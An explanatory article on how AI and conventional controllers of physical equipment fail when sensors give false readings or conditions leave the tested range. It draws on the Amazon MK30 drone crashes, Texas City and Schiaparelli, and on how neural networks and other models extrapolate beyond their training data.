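# AI control of physical equipment when sensor readings leave the tested range

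## How an AI controller depends on its sensors

A controller is the software that reads a machine's sensors and determines what the machine does next. Autopilots and heating systems have had controllers for decades, and engineers wrote most of those rule by rule. In an AI controller, at least one part is trained on data, such as a neural network that finds the lane in a camera image or one that picks fan speeds for a data centre's cooling plant. Companies now run AI controllers in driverless taxis, delivery drones and industrial equipment.

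A controller receives information about the world only through its sensors. If a sensor fails, or the weather goes beyond the conditions covered in training and testing, the controller can issue badly wrong commands while the system reports nothing unusual. This is a problem for anyone who has to deploy such a machine or judge whether it is fit to run, because it can appear to be working normally until it does something dangerous.

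### Two drones that shut down in mid-air

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's delivery drones crashed at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. Both were MK30s, six-propeller aircraft that take off, fly and land on their own. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of Bloomberg's reporting, gives the fullest account. Shortly before 10 a.m., the first drone dropped a package at a dummy house, flew back to an asphalt pad and began to land. At 217 feet it cut the power to all six propellers. Four minutes later, the second drone did the same at 183 feet. Free fall from either height takes less than four seconds, so a human supervisor had no realistic chance to intervene.

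The false altitudes came from lidar, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. After a software update, the lidar readings led the flight software to register a landing, so it stopped the motors, as it should after a landing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, gave the probable cause as a wrong altitude reading that stemmed from a new software update and made the motors lose power, according to the copy of its record on RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025) quotes an NTSB statement that the drones "erroneously determined they had touched down".

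The altitude error and the software update are well established, but the rain is only probable, and less certain than most retellings suggest. Bloomberg reports that the drones flew through light rain, and attributes to the NTSB the finding that the update made the lidar more easily confused by rain. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says that the board's final report found no rain in the area that day. The two accounts may be compatible. For an MK30 crash at the same range in February 2025, NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) used a weather observation made 20 minutes after the accident at an airport station one nautical mile away. If the December report relied on a similar observation, it could have missed a light shower over the range, but this is a guess.

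Amazon declined to tell Bloomberg how its altitude sensing works, so this explanation is partly inferred. A lidar altimeter measures the time t between sending a pulse and receiving its echo, then calculates the distance as d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light. An echo takes about 440 billionths of a second from 217 feet (66 metres), and about two billionths from a water drop 30 centimetres below the lens. The receiver ignores echoes that are too faint, and according to DroneDJ the update made the lidar more sensitive. A more sensitive receiver detects dark or distant ground better, but it may also accept the weak echo of a raindrop. A run of such echoes would give an altitude reading of roughly zero.

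In control engineering, the MK30's motors are called actuators, the parts that act on the world. In other machines, these might be valves, brakes or heaters. The flight software, motors and altitude sensor form a closed loop, in which thrust changes the drone's height, the height changes the next reading, and the reading changes the thrust. This loop corrects small errors as long as the readings match the drone's actual height. If a gust pushes the drone down, the reading falls and the software adds thrust. While the lidar falsely read near zero at 217 feet, the loop could not make that correction, because the lidar altitude was the same for a falling drone as for a parked one.

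### The missing switches

The previous model, the MK27, had a second way to detect a landing. Two metal prongs called squat switches stuck out from its underside, and the ground pushed them in when the drone landed. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the MK27 confirmed a landing if two of its three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) agreed. Amazon left the switches off the MK30. Bloomberg could not establish why, though it notes that engineers often remove parts to save cost and weight. The MK30 also drops its packages from about 13 feet up, so it no longer needs to land in customers' gardens.

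Three people familiar with the crashes told Bloomberg that the switches might have prevented them. Amazon calls this reporting misleading. Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident, and that the company had found ways to replicate the removed sensors. Her caution is fair as a general point about design, since switches jam, and ice or mud can jam two at once. It is much weaker when applied to 16 December, because under a two-of-three rule a false lidar reading would not have stopped the propellers on either aircraft unless one of its switches had also failed. A better reason for doubt is that the evidence for this rule comes from one anonymous source. Amazon's repair still supports the account of Bloomberg's sources, since Kudrna said that the drone now uses multiple sensor inputs so that an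 errant lidar reading cannot cause an accident.

The MK30 did have other backups. Chain Store Age describes a separate monitoring computer that tracks the main flight-control algorithm and can switch to a backup controller if it detects an anomaly. Amazon says its engineers test the drone by stopping a motor or disabling the main flight computer in mid-flight and checking that the drone still gets home. In both tests, a part stops working. A second computer doesn't protect against a false altitude reading if it uses the same reading, because it will reach the same answer and find no anomaly.

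Having a second aircraft in the air did not help either. Two lidar units are very unlikely to break by chance within four minutes of each other. The drones presumably carried the same update and flew in the same weather, which would make this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several sensors or machines at once.

### How sensors go wrong

Engineers usually sort sensor faults by what happens to the reading. Weather can produce all of the common ones.

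| Fault | What happens to the reading | A weather cause |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | It is off by a constant amount | Direct sun keeps an outdoor thermometer several degrees above the air temperature |
| Drift | Its error changes slowly, so the same true value gives a different reading over time | Air pressure falls as a storm comes in, and a barometric altimeter creeps up by about 8 metres per hectopascal |
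| Freezing | It stays at an old value | Ice seals an altimeter's pressure port, and the altimeter goes on showing the height at which the port closed |
| Saturation | It sticks at the maximum, because the true value lies beyond the largest one the sensor can report | Low sun shines into a camera and turns part of the image uniformly white |
| Dropout | It stops arriving | Dense fog scatters a lidar's pulses, and no echo comes back from the road |
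| Noise | It jumps about at random around the true value | Gusts across a pressure port make the altitude jitter |

Real faults do not always fit the list. An altitude reading of zero at 217 feet is a bias of 217 feet, but this one appeared with a particular software version and, probably, in particular weather. Amazon had a similar problem in Phoenix, where it began flying the MK30 commercially in November 2024. Dust there could interfere with an altitude sensor and, in what Amazon calls "extremely rare cases", give the drone an inaccurate altitude. The company says this never caused a safety event in service, but it paused deliveries in January 2025. According to FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, approved a test plan on 12 March that covered updates to the altitude sensing.

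The faults also differ in how easy they are to notice. Dropout is the most obvious because the sensor gives no reading. A reading that stays at its maximum, or does not fluctuate for ten minutes, should make an engineer suspicious. Bias and slow drift are harder to notice because a working sensor could have produced each value.

### Four cases

An unfamiliar situation and a false reading are separate problems that are easily confused. A controller's tested range is the set of conditions, and of combinations of sensor values, that its training and testing covered. An input to the controller's learned parts is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the data on which the model trained. Neither term describes whether a reading is true. A thermometer can correctly report a heat wave that nobody tested for, and it can be wrong by eight degrees on a mild afternoon that is well within the tested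 range.

Four combinations matter in practice. Take a cooling plant with an outdoor thermometer and a controller whose training data stop at 40°C.

1. Conditions are outside the tested range and the reading is right. The air reaches 47°C and the thermometer reports 47°C. A better sensor would change nothing, because the trouble lies in what the controller does with a true number that is new to it. Flooded roads, which have caught out Waymo's driverless taxis, fall under this case as long as the sensors register the water correctly.

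2. Conditions are normal and the reading is wrong and looks abnormal. The thermometer reports −60°C in July. A simple limit on plausible values catches this, and what remains is to decide how the plant should run without its thermometer.

3. Conditions are normal and the reading is wrong but looks normal. The air is at 30°C and the thermometer reports 22°C. There is nothing odd about 22°C. A limit on plausible values lets it through, and so does a test for OOD input that looks at this one reading alone. It takes a comparison with something else, such as a second thermometer or the rate at which the plant is warming up. The difference between a reading and the value expected from other sensors or from physics is known as a residual, and here it is the main clue.

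4. Conditions are outside the tested range and the wrong reading looks normal. The air reaches 47°C, but the thermometer's scale ends at 40°C, so it saturates and reports 40°C. The controller handles 40°C routinely and cools the plant for that temperature, which is too little. Comparisons are less trustworthy than in case 3, because the same heat may be affecting the other sensors, and because engineers will have checked the physics behind the expected value on milder days.

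An obviously false reading can also occur in unfamiliar conditions. It can go under case 2 because the same check catches it, although stopping the machine safely may be harder in a storm.

The Pendleton drones belong to case 3. An altitude near zero is an ordinary reading for a drone, since it occurs at the start and end of every flight. The first drone got this reading during a landing sequence, shortly before it was due to land. The lidar's zero was abnormal only because the propellers were holding the aircraft up at 217 feet at the time. Accounts of the weather differ, but dry weather and light rain both count as normal conditions, since Amazon had announced the MK30 with a "new capability to fly in light rain".

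Amazon told GeekWire that tests at this site are meant to push aircraft "past their limits", so a crash there need not mean that ordinary service was unsafe. But the flight Bloomberg describes, a parcel drop and a return to the pad in light rain, does not sound like a test to destruction. The software update is a more serious complication. Amazon reported 5,166 MK30 test flights in an article from early 2025, but if the update changed how the lidar responds to rain, earlier flights through rain did not cover the new version. On that stricter view of the tested range, the crashes are closer to case 4. Case 3 still seems the better fit based on the weather and the flight, which an operator can observe. But anyone who approves an update to sensor software should assume that the tested range has shrunk until someone repeats the relevant tests.

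### Learned and hand-written controllers

The crashes were probably not an AI failure in the strict sense. *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), from the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), attributes them to an "AI malfunction", but that summary is machine-written. Neither Bloomberg's account nor the NTSB's probable cause describes the landing decision as learned from data. Both are consistent with ordinary control software that uses a rule to register a landing from an altitude reading. The MK30 has a perception system that looks for clear landing spots, and such software usually involves training, but neither source connects it with the crashes.

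The accident is still relevant to AI controllers, because a false reading can mislead them as well as controllers that follow written rules. A network trained only on flights in which a lidar altitude of zero meant the vehicle was on the ground could easily come to rely on that signal as heavily as any written rule does.

The two kinds differ in what anyone can find out beforehand. According to Bloomberg's source, the MK27's rule was to confirm a landing if two of three sensors agreed. An engineer can read that rule and see that one false lidar reading does no harm. If someone removes the switches without replacing them, the rule becomes "confirm a landing if the lidar reads about zero", and the engineer can see without a test flight that one false reading will stop the motors.

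A neural network could instead make the decision from the lidar, a barometric altimeter, a camera and the load on the motors, and it might well do better. If its training flights included lidar faults, it may have learned to largely disregard a lidar reading of zero while the motors carry the aircraft's full weight, but it may not have. The network consists of a large number of numerical weights, none of which can be read as a rule for what to do when the lidar indicates ground and everything else indicates flight. If that combination never came up in training, the output is a by-product of fitting other situations, and engineers have to run the network on such inputs to find out what it is.

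A readable rule only helps if somebody reads it with the right question in mind, and large control programs contain thousands of rules that interact. Amazon's engineers could have inspected the MK30's landing logic line by line if it was hand-written, yet two drones still fell. Many AI controllers also combine a neural network, which turns camera images into a distance or a list of obstacles, with a written rule that acts on the result. Engineers can read the rule, but they can't check the network by reading it, and a badly wrong estimate from the network can reach the rule as a normal-looking number.

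## Tracing how a wrong reading becomes a wrong action

A false reading does no harm until the machine acts on it, and several steps usually come in between. Engineers can trace those steps on paper before the machine runs. They start by listing every sensor, including those the controller ignores, because a spare sensor may later serve as a check. *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction* (2018), a study of a lander that the European Space Agency (ESA) lost on Mars, lists a sun sensor, a unit that measures rotation and acceleration, a radar altimeter, and three pairs of landing accelerometers that had no part in the control loop.

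For each sensor, the engineers trace one fault at a time: bias, drift, freezing, saturation, dropout and noise. If an error can go in either direction, they trace both, because the consequences are often opposite. Each trace has four steps.

1. Estimate: work out what the software calculates from the faulty reading, and which later calculations reuse the result.
2. Decision: find the command that follows, and check whether the false value crosses a threshold that switches the machine into another mode.
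3. Actuator: work out what the motor, valve or compressor then does, and how far it can go.
4. Sensor: work out how the machine responds, and what the faulty sensor will read next.

They repeat the trace with the new reading until the machine settles, hits a physical limit or does something an operator would notice. They continue past the actuator because, in a closed loop, the last step can hide the fault completely.

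### A cold store that warms by six degrees

In a cold store meant to stay at 4°C, a thermometer measures the air and a controller sets how hard the compressor works. The controller keeps increasing the cooling while the reading is above 4°C and keeps reducing it while the reading is below, settling only when the reading is exactly 4°C. Engineers call this integral action. It is standard in industrial temperature control because it compensates for warm days and full shelves without manual adjustment.

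Now suppose the thermometer drifts, so that each day it reads 0.1°C lower for the same true temperature. On the first day the air is at 4.0°C and the reading is 3.9°C. The controller runs the compressor less, the air warms to 4.1°C, and the reading returns to 4.0°C. The same thing happens the next day, starting from 4.1°C.

The general result takes three lines:

- reading = true value + sensor error
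- the controller makes the reading equal the target
- so true value = target − sensor error

After 60 days the sensor error is −6°C, so the true temperature is 4 − (−6) = 10°C while the display still shows 4°C. While the drift continues, the reading lags below the target, but only by about a hundredth of a degree in a loop that settles within a few hours. If the thermometer had drifted upwards by the same amount, the store would be at −2°C and the goods would be freezing.

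The only visible sign is that the compressor has less heat to remove. If the surroundings stay at 20°C, the difference between the outside and inside temperatures falls from 16°C to 10°C. If nearly all the heat enters through the walls, in proportion to that difference, the compressor removes 37.5% less heat on day 60 than on day 0. A manager may notice only a lower electricity bill, if anything. But if the surroundings warm from 20°C to 26°C over the same two months, as they might in spring, the difference is 16°C on both days and the compressor removes the same amount of heat, so even that sign is absent.

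Without the control loop, this fault would be obvious, because a compressor running at fixed effort would keep the store at 4°C while the display fell to −2°C. The loop removes the whole error from the display by letting the store warm by the same amount. A cruder controller, which changes the cooling only in proportion to the gap between the display and the setpoint, removes less of the error and so makes the fault easier to see. If each degree of gap changes the cooling nine times as much as each degree of warming in the store changes the heat leaking through the walls, the store settles at 9.4°C and the display at 3.4°C, which an alert operator might question.

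Other faults in the same thermometer lead to quite different places.

| Fault | What the controller does | What happens to the store | Display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias of −2°C | Cuts cooling until the gap closes | It settles at 6°C | 4°C |
| Frozen at 4.3°C | Keeps adding cooling, because the gap never closes | It cools until the compressor is at full power, perhaps far below freezing | 4.3°C |
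| Frozen at 3.7°C | Cuts cooling to nothing | It warms towards the outside temperature | 3.7°C |
| Saturation at 10°C, after a power cut has warmed the store to 15°C | Runs the compressor at full power | It recovers normally | 10°C, then correct |
| Dropout, where the software fills the gap with zero | Cuts cooling to nothing | It warms towards the outside temperature | 0°C |
| Noise of ±0.5°C | Changes the compressor's speed constantly | It averages about 4°C, with extra wear on the compressor | Jumps about |

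The two frozen readings are only 0.6°C apart, and either would look fine at a glance, yet one can freeze the goods and the other spoils them. Saturation is harmless here because full power is the right response to both 10°C and 15°C. The outcome of a dropout depends on the value a programmer chose to replace the missing reading. Early smart thermostats had a related problem. According to MITRE's *You Call This Artificial “Intelligence”?*, houses got very cold when the thermostats' batteries died, and later versions had protections in the code.

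### How a learned controller leaves its training data

The same algebra applies to the cold store whether the controller is a few lines of written code or a neural network, provided that it removes any lasting gap between the reading and the target. But a network can also end up with inputs unlike those it was trained on. Suppose its training logs cover a store between 3°C and 5°C. By day 60, the controller's own corrections have warmed the air to 10°C, a tenth of a degree at a time, while the thermometer still reads 4°C. If the network also receives the outside temperature and the compressor's effort, its inputs now form a combination that appears nowhere in its logs.

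A controller can move a machine into states that its training data doesn't cover, even when every sensor is accurate. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, distinguishes three errors that arise when engineers train a network on recorded data and then put it in a control loop.

- The identification error comes from the way engineers collect the data. A humanoid robot would fall over without control, so an ordinary controller has to run during the recording. It reacts to every bump, which means that its commands correlate with disturbances nobody measured, and the network learns some of this noise as if it were the robot's own behaviour.
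- The action error appears once the network starts to act. Its commands change which states the machine visits, so it has to work in states that differ from those in its training data.
- The tracking error is what remains if engineers let the network go on learning in operation. The best weights depend on the machine's current state, and because that state keeps moving, the network's weights are always somewhat behind.

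Lippi derives an approximate size for the action error: Δx ≈ (I − Φ)⁻¹Λθ̃, where Δx is the shift in the machine's state, θ̃ is the error in the network's weights, Λ turns that error into a push on the machine in one time step, and Φ describes how much of a deviation survives into the next step. With a single variable and 90% of each deviation surviving, the factor (1 − 0.9)⁻¹ is 10, so a weight error that pushes the machine 0.1 degrees off course at every step eventually shifts it by a full degree. Near the ideal operating point, the loss in performance grows with the square of the shift. The formula holds only for small shifts around a loop that an ordinary controller already keeps stable.

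Lippi's experiment goes further outside the tested range. It simulates one exoskeleton joint as a Duffing oscillator, whose restoring force has a linear term and a cubic term in displacement. An ordinary controller first moved the joint in a sine wave, 0.3 radians either way, for 150 samples. At that size the cubic term is only about 1% of the linear one, so it barely affected the data, but at 2 radians it would be more than half. Lippi trained a small network on what the ordinary controller had left uncorrected, froze its weights, added its output to the ordinary controller's commands, and commanded much larger movements.

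With the frozen network, the joint's motion diverged in 64 of 100 runs. In the other 36, the mean squared tracking error was 0.1218, compared with 0.2037 for the ordinary controller alone. Averaging only those 36 runs would show a 40% improvement, even though the controller failed in most runs. The problem was not apparent from the training result, because the network's mean squared error on the calibration data was only 0.0001.

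The experiment supports the practical warning better than it supports the theory. Lippi attributes the failures to the action error, but the new task itself required large movements, and any controller that followed them would have taken the joint beyond the calibration data. A run with the same frozen network and the original small movements would have shown how much of the shift the network causes by itself. The result also comes from a single simulated joint.

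Letting the network continue to learn reduced the tracking error to 0.0044, but only at a suitable learning rate. The average error was 0.7096 when it learned too slowly, and 19.31 when it learned too fast with no cap on the size of its updates. Both errors are worse than with no network. Lippi gives an upper limit for a safe learning rate, 2/L, where L measures how sharply the loss curves, but says L is impractical to compute during operation. The experiment used a fixed cap on each update instead. A classical adaptive controller, with no neural network, had an error of 0.0062 on the same joint and stayed stable. For a machine this simple, the classical controller would be easier to defend to a safety reviewer.

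Continued learning would not help in the cold store anyway. The sensor reading there matches the target, so a network that learns from the difference between them has no error to correct. The fault is in the relation between the reading and the actual air temperature, and a controller can adapt to that only if it has a model of its own sensor.

Nuchkrua and Boonto (2026), in *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees*, used simulation to test a controller that predicts each sensor reading, measures how improbable the actual reading was, and revises its model in small, limited steps when the mismatch grows. In one scenario the machine stayed the same, but after step 300 its sensors drifted smoothly until the main reading was 35% too high, with some of a second variable mixed in. A controller with a fixed model had a lasting tracking error.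 A more cautious version with wider safety margins stayed within its limits but could not remove the bias. The adaptive controller also stayed within its limits and returned to accurate tracking.

Those limits, at −3 and 3, were generous for a task that required swinging between −1 and 1. A sensor that reads 35% high also makes the machine move only about three quarters of the intended distance, which is safer than moving too far. A sensor that read low would have been a harder test.

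A more basic difficulty is that in a nearly linear machine like this one, a change in the sensors and a change in the machine can produce almost the same record of commands and readings. The controller needs outside knowledge to tell which has changed. If it revises the wrong part of its model, it may predict the readings well and still misjudge the true state. Likewise, falling compressor effort in the cold store fits a drifting thermometer, a new door seal or fewer deliveries. Statistical tests can detect a slow drift sooner, but they don't identify which of these caused it. A technician with a second thermometer could find out in a few minutes.

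### Texas City: a falling level in a filling tower

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the official report of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board. The plant had no AI, so a human operator made the decisions in this loop and worked the valves through an ordinary computerised control system.

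The crew was restarting a 170-foot distillation tower. For over three hours they pumped in flammable liquid while none, or almost none, came out. The level transmitter covered only about five feet near the bottom. Investigators later worked out the true level.

| Time | Level shown | True level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 feet (93% of span) | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 feet (88%) | 98 feet |
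| 12:42 p.m. | 8 feet (80%) | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 feet (78%) | 158 feet |

According to the CSB, the false reading likely occurred because the transmitter's calibration did not match the liquid's actual density at operating temperatures. This type of transmitter measures the buoyancy of a body hanging in the liquid. Once the liquid covers that body, the reading depends only on the liquid's density, not its level. As the furnace heated the liquid, the liquid became less dense, so the reading fell while the tower filled. This is case 4 from the previous section, in which conditions are beyond the tested range and the wrong reading looks normal.

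The operator expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up, so the falling reading made sense to him. A separate high-level alarm should have sounded, but worn and misaligned parts had jammed it, and he took the lack of an alarm as confirmation of the reading. The sight glass, which should have let someone check the level by eye, had been unreadable for years. He kept the outlet valve shut because he believed the tower was safe as long as the reading stayed within the transmitter's span.

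The flow meters offered a better clue. They showed 20,000 barrels a day going in and 4,100 coming out. The outflow reading was also false, since the CSB concluded that probably nothing was leaving, but even these two readings implied that nearly 1,900 barrels accumulated between 10:10 a.m. and 12:59 p.m., so the level could not have been falling. A residual like this exposes a plausible false reading, but the control system showed the two flows on separate screens and did not calculate the balance.

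The operator's eventual correction made things worse for a while, which a trace ending when the operator opened the valve would have missed. The operator began opening the outlet valve at 12:42 p.m., and liquid started to flow out at 12:59. This hot liquid passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming feed, which rapidly heated the tower's contents. The total amount of liquid was now falling, but the liquid expanded as it heated, so its level kept rising. At 1:14 p.m. it spilled over the top into the vapour pipe. Relief valves opened and sent it to a drum with an open stack, from which it escaped as a geyser and formed the cloud that exploded.

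The transmitter was only partly to blame. The startup procedure required the outlet valve to be on automatic control with a target level of 50%. The false reading never fell below 78% while the tower was filling, so an automatic controller following that procedure would have opened the valve and kept it open. The false reading was dangerous because the crew had departed from the procedure. Operators feared that a low level would cut the flow to the furnace and shut down the startup, and most earlier startups had also run with high levels. A controller trained on the logs of those startups could well have learned to run with high levels too. The CSB attributes the accident mainly to safety and organisational failings at every level of BP.

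An earlier safety review concluded that the tower could not credibly overfill, citing the level transmitter and its alarm. The reviewers ruled out the accident by assuming that the sensors worked, but tracing a fault requires assuming that they have failed. According to the CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, the American Petroleum Institute has since revised its guidance on pressure relief to address overfilling as a potential hazard.

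### Schiaparelli: an altitude below the ground

Schiaparelli, ESA's test lander, had no AI either. Ordinary flight software ran its descent on 19 October 2016, starting each stage when preset conditions were met. The parachute opened normally at an altitude of 12 km and a speed of 1,730 km/h, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the official inquiry's report, reconstructs what followed.

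As the parachute filled, the lander swung faster than its motion sensor could measure, so the sensor saturated and set a flag. The software calculated the lander's orientation by adding up its rotation over time. While the flag was set, it used the sensor's maximum rate, as if the lander were turning steadily in one direction, though it was actually swinging back and forth. By the time the flag cleared, the calculated orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, which is nearly upside down.

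The length of this episode mattered most. The engineers believed the flag would last 15 milliseconds. At 150 degrees per second, a rate their own simulations had shown the lander could exceed, that would add an error of about 2 degrees, while a little over a second would add 165 degrees. Tolker-Nielsen concludes that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds. The sensor had not broken, and the inquiry found that the team should have expected rotation this fast.

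For almost a minute the wrong orientation had no serious effect. Then the radar altimeter switched on and measured the distance to the ground correctly. The software converted that distance to an altitude by multiplying it by the cosine of the lander's calculated tilt. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a true distance of 3.7 km becomes an altitude of about −3.6 km.

The software checked the radar against the motion sensor, and the check failed for more than five seconds. The designers had planned for a faulty radar but not for a wrong orientation estimate. They had also reasoned that the lander could not land without its radar, so after the time limit the software accepted the radar data anyway and kept converting it with the wrong tilt.

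An altitude reading below ground satisfied the Schiaparelli lander's condition for dropping its parachute. The thrusters then fired. They were set to stop once the lander's combined energy of height and speed fell below a threshold, and the large negative height put it below that threshold immediately. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017) reports that the thrusters ran for 3 seconds instead of 30. The lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the surface at roughly 540 km/h.

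This is close to case 2, a wrong reading that looks abnormal. The lander's motion was outside what the team had prepared for, but the saturation flag and the negative altitude were plain signs of trouble. Tolker-Nielsen recommends checking that an altitude is not negative and does not drop from 3.7 km to below zero within a second. The radar echoes were another sign, because a lander hanging upside down would not have received them from the ground.

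The crash also shows that the first commands to trace are those that nobody can reverse. Each deserves a trace from every sensor that can trigger it, including sensors whose readings reach it only through a chain of calculations. The cold store's controller can undo its mistake once someone replaces the thermometer, but Schiaparelli could not reattach its parachute, and the Amazon drones had less than four seconds after their motors stopped. Even if Schiaparelli's software had rejected the negative altitude, it would have had no usable altitude. The inquiry board believed that a landing might still have been possible by using the radar to work out the lander's tilt, but the software had no mode for doing so.

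## Working out what the model does beyond its training data

To trace a fault through a learned controller, engineers need to know what it outputs for inputs beyond its training data (its extrapolation). This depends on the model's design as well as on what it learned, so two controllers with the same test accuracy can change a fan's speed in opposite directions on the first unusually hot day.

### How each type of model continues

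A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, this function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged, so its graph is two straight lines joined at a kink. With a single input, the network's output is a chain of straight segments, and training puts the kinks where the data curve. Beyond the last kink, the output continues in a straight line indefinitely.

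Suppose engineers fit a ReLU network to y = x² using values of x from −1 to 4. At x = 4 the curve's height is 16 and its slope is 8, so a good fit ends in a segment close to the line 8x − 16. At x = 10 this line gives 64, but the true value is 100. The line's error is x² − (8x − 16) = (x − 4)², which is 1 at x = 5, 36 at x = 10 and 256 at x = 20. At x = −1 the curve's slope is −2, so the network predicts about 19 at x = −10, where the true value is also 100.

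Real networks only approximate these figures. If the last segment is half a unit wide, for example, its slope is the average over that stretch, 7.5, and the prediction at x = 10 is 61. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a ten-unit network on this same interval and measured a maximum error of 0.270 inside it. An engineer who saw only that number would have no reason to expect an error of more than 30 at x = 10.

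In a tanh network, each unit levels off at −1 or 1. Once the input is far enough out, all the units that depend on it have levelled off, and the output stops changing. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) proved in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* that, along any direction from the origin, a ReLU network of any fixed depth and width approaches a straight line and a tanh network approaches a constant. The constant need not be near the last value in the data. Rocha and colleagues fitted x² between −3 and 3 with sigmoid units, which level off in the same way. The target reached 9 at the edges, but the network flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

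Many newer networks, including many transformers, use a smoother activation function called GELU. Rocha and colleagues found that a GELU network usually keeps growing on both sides, even though a single GELU unit is almost flat for large negative sums and almost straight for large positive ones. In a network fitted to x², 34 of the 64 units had positive input weights and kept rising to the right, while the other 30 had negative weights and kept rising to the left. The network's final slopes were 5.50 and −5.93, and at x = 200 it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. Of 15 such networks, 14 grew without limit on both sides. When tracing a fault, it is safer to treat a GELU network like a ReLU network.

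A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of thresholds and returns the average training value in the group where the input lands. The outermost group has no outer limit, so if its training data run from x = 3.5 to x = 4 and average about 14, the tree returns about 14 at x = 4, x = 10 and x = 1,000. Random forests and boosted trees combine the outputs of many such trees, so their predictions also stay constant beyond the training data.

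A Gaussian process predicts the output for a new input by combining the training outputs according to how similar their inputs are to the new one. The usual similarity measures fade with distance, so the prediction returns to the prior mean as inputs move away from the training data. Engineers choose this value before fitting the model, and it is often zero or the average of the training outputs. The process also gives an uncertainty estimate, which rises as the prediction approaches the prior mean. This estimate makes the prediction safer to use only if another part of the controller acts on it.

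For example, suppose the cooling plant's logs stop at 40°C. At that temperature the fans run at 80%, and their speed has been rising by 3 percentage points per degree. The average fan speed in the logs is 50%.

| Model | Beyond the data | x² at x = 10 (true value 100) | Fan speed at 47°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU or GELU network | Continues in a nearly straight line | About 64 | 101%, so the fans run flat out |
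| Tanh network | Flattens out | A plateau, probably above 16 | Probably a little above 80% |
| Decision tree | Repeats its last value | About 14 | About 77%, if the last group covers 38–40°C |
| Gaussian process | Returns to its prior mean | 0, if that is the prior mean | Falls back towards 50% |

The straight line does best in both columns only because the correct output keeps rising. It would do worst in a machine that needs less effort beyond some point. The Gaussian process is the most worrying model in the cooling plant because it can slow the fans as the day gets hotter.

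Engineers can check their own model by holding all inputs but one at typical values, moving that one far outside its range in the training data, and plotting the output. This takes minutes and doesn't require moving any machinery. However, it varies only one input at a time, so it doesn't show what the model does when several inputs are unusual at once. Ten inputs that can each be unusually high or low give 1,024 combinations.

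It is easy to overlook that a network that receives the date as a running number has to extrapolate from its first day in service. Ziyin and colleagues trained ReLU and tanh networks on the weekly temperature of a Japanese island, and neither usefully continued the seasonal pattern. They proposed a wavy activation function called Snake, but Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022) found in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* that Snake networks consistently failed to continue periodic signals. A simpler fix is to give the network the time of year, which always falls between January and December.

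### When the straight line is right

A ReLU network has a finite number of kinks, so it must become straight eventually, but that alone leaves open how soon. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, gave what became the standard answer. Take a direction v from the origin and go a distance t along it. As t grows, a further step h changes the output by an amount that approaches a constant times h:

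f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → βᵥh

The slope βᵥ depends on the direction and the training data. The remaining error in the slope shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

The proof covers two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared error in the "neural tangent kernel" regime, which assumes that the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and learns in infinitely small steps. No real controller meets these conditions. However, Xu and colleagues trained ordinary networks with various depths, widths and learning rates. Straight lines fitted the outputs of these networks just outside the training data with an R² always above 0.99.

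Their second theorem is more useful to someone who collects training data. If the true relation is linear, the same kind of network recovers it everywhere, given enough data covering every direction from the origin. Engineers commonly subtract the average from each input, so the origin is an average day and the directions are combinations such as "hotter and drier than usual". In the experiments, the networks extrapolated much worse when some inputs took only one sign or when one input never varied. If a cooling plant always ran at the same water pressure, a network trained on its data can't learn the effect of pressure, even if that effect is linear.

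Rocha and colleagues conclude from these results that, in general, a model extrapolates correctly only if it can exactly represent the process that produced the data. Their clearest evidence is a ReLU network trained on the absolute value of x, a function made of two straight lines. The network continues this function beyond the training data with essentially no error. The training data must also include every point where the slope changes, so a network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth cannot predict the other 47.

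The rule is too strict for most engineering decisions because it requires exactness, while a controller's error only has to be small enough for its machine to tolerate. In the x² example, the straight line is still within 4% of the truth at x = 5. The experiments also use small networks with one or two inputs. They are good evidence that more data from the same range won't fix extrapolation, but they don't show how far beyond that range a particular controller can safely operate.

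### Why a classifier grows more confident far from its data

Many AI controllers contain a classifier, for example to decide whether a camera image shows a clear road. The controller could be designed to slow down when the classifier's confidence is low. However, *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that ReLU classifiers can be highly confident on inputs far from their training data, so the controller might not slow down when it should.

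A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. With two classes, only the gap g between the scores matters, and the confidence in the higher-scoring class is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). In a ReLU network, each score follows a straight line far from the data. Unless the two lines have the same slope, the gap between them grows without limit as distance increases, and the confidence approaches 100%.

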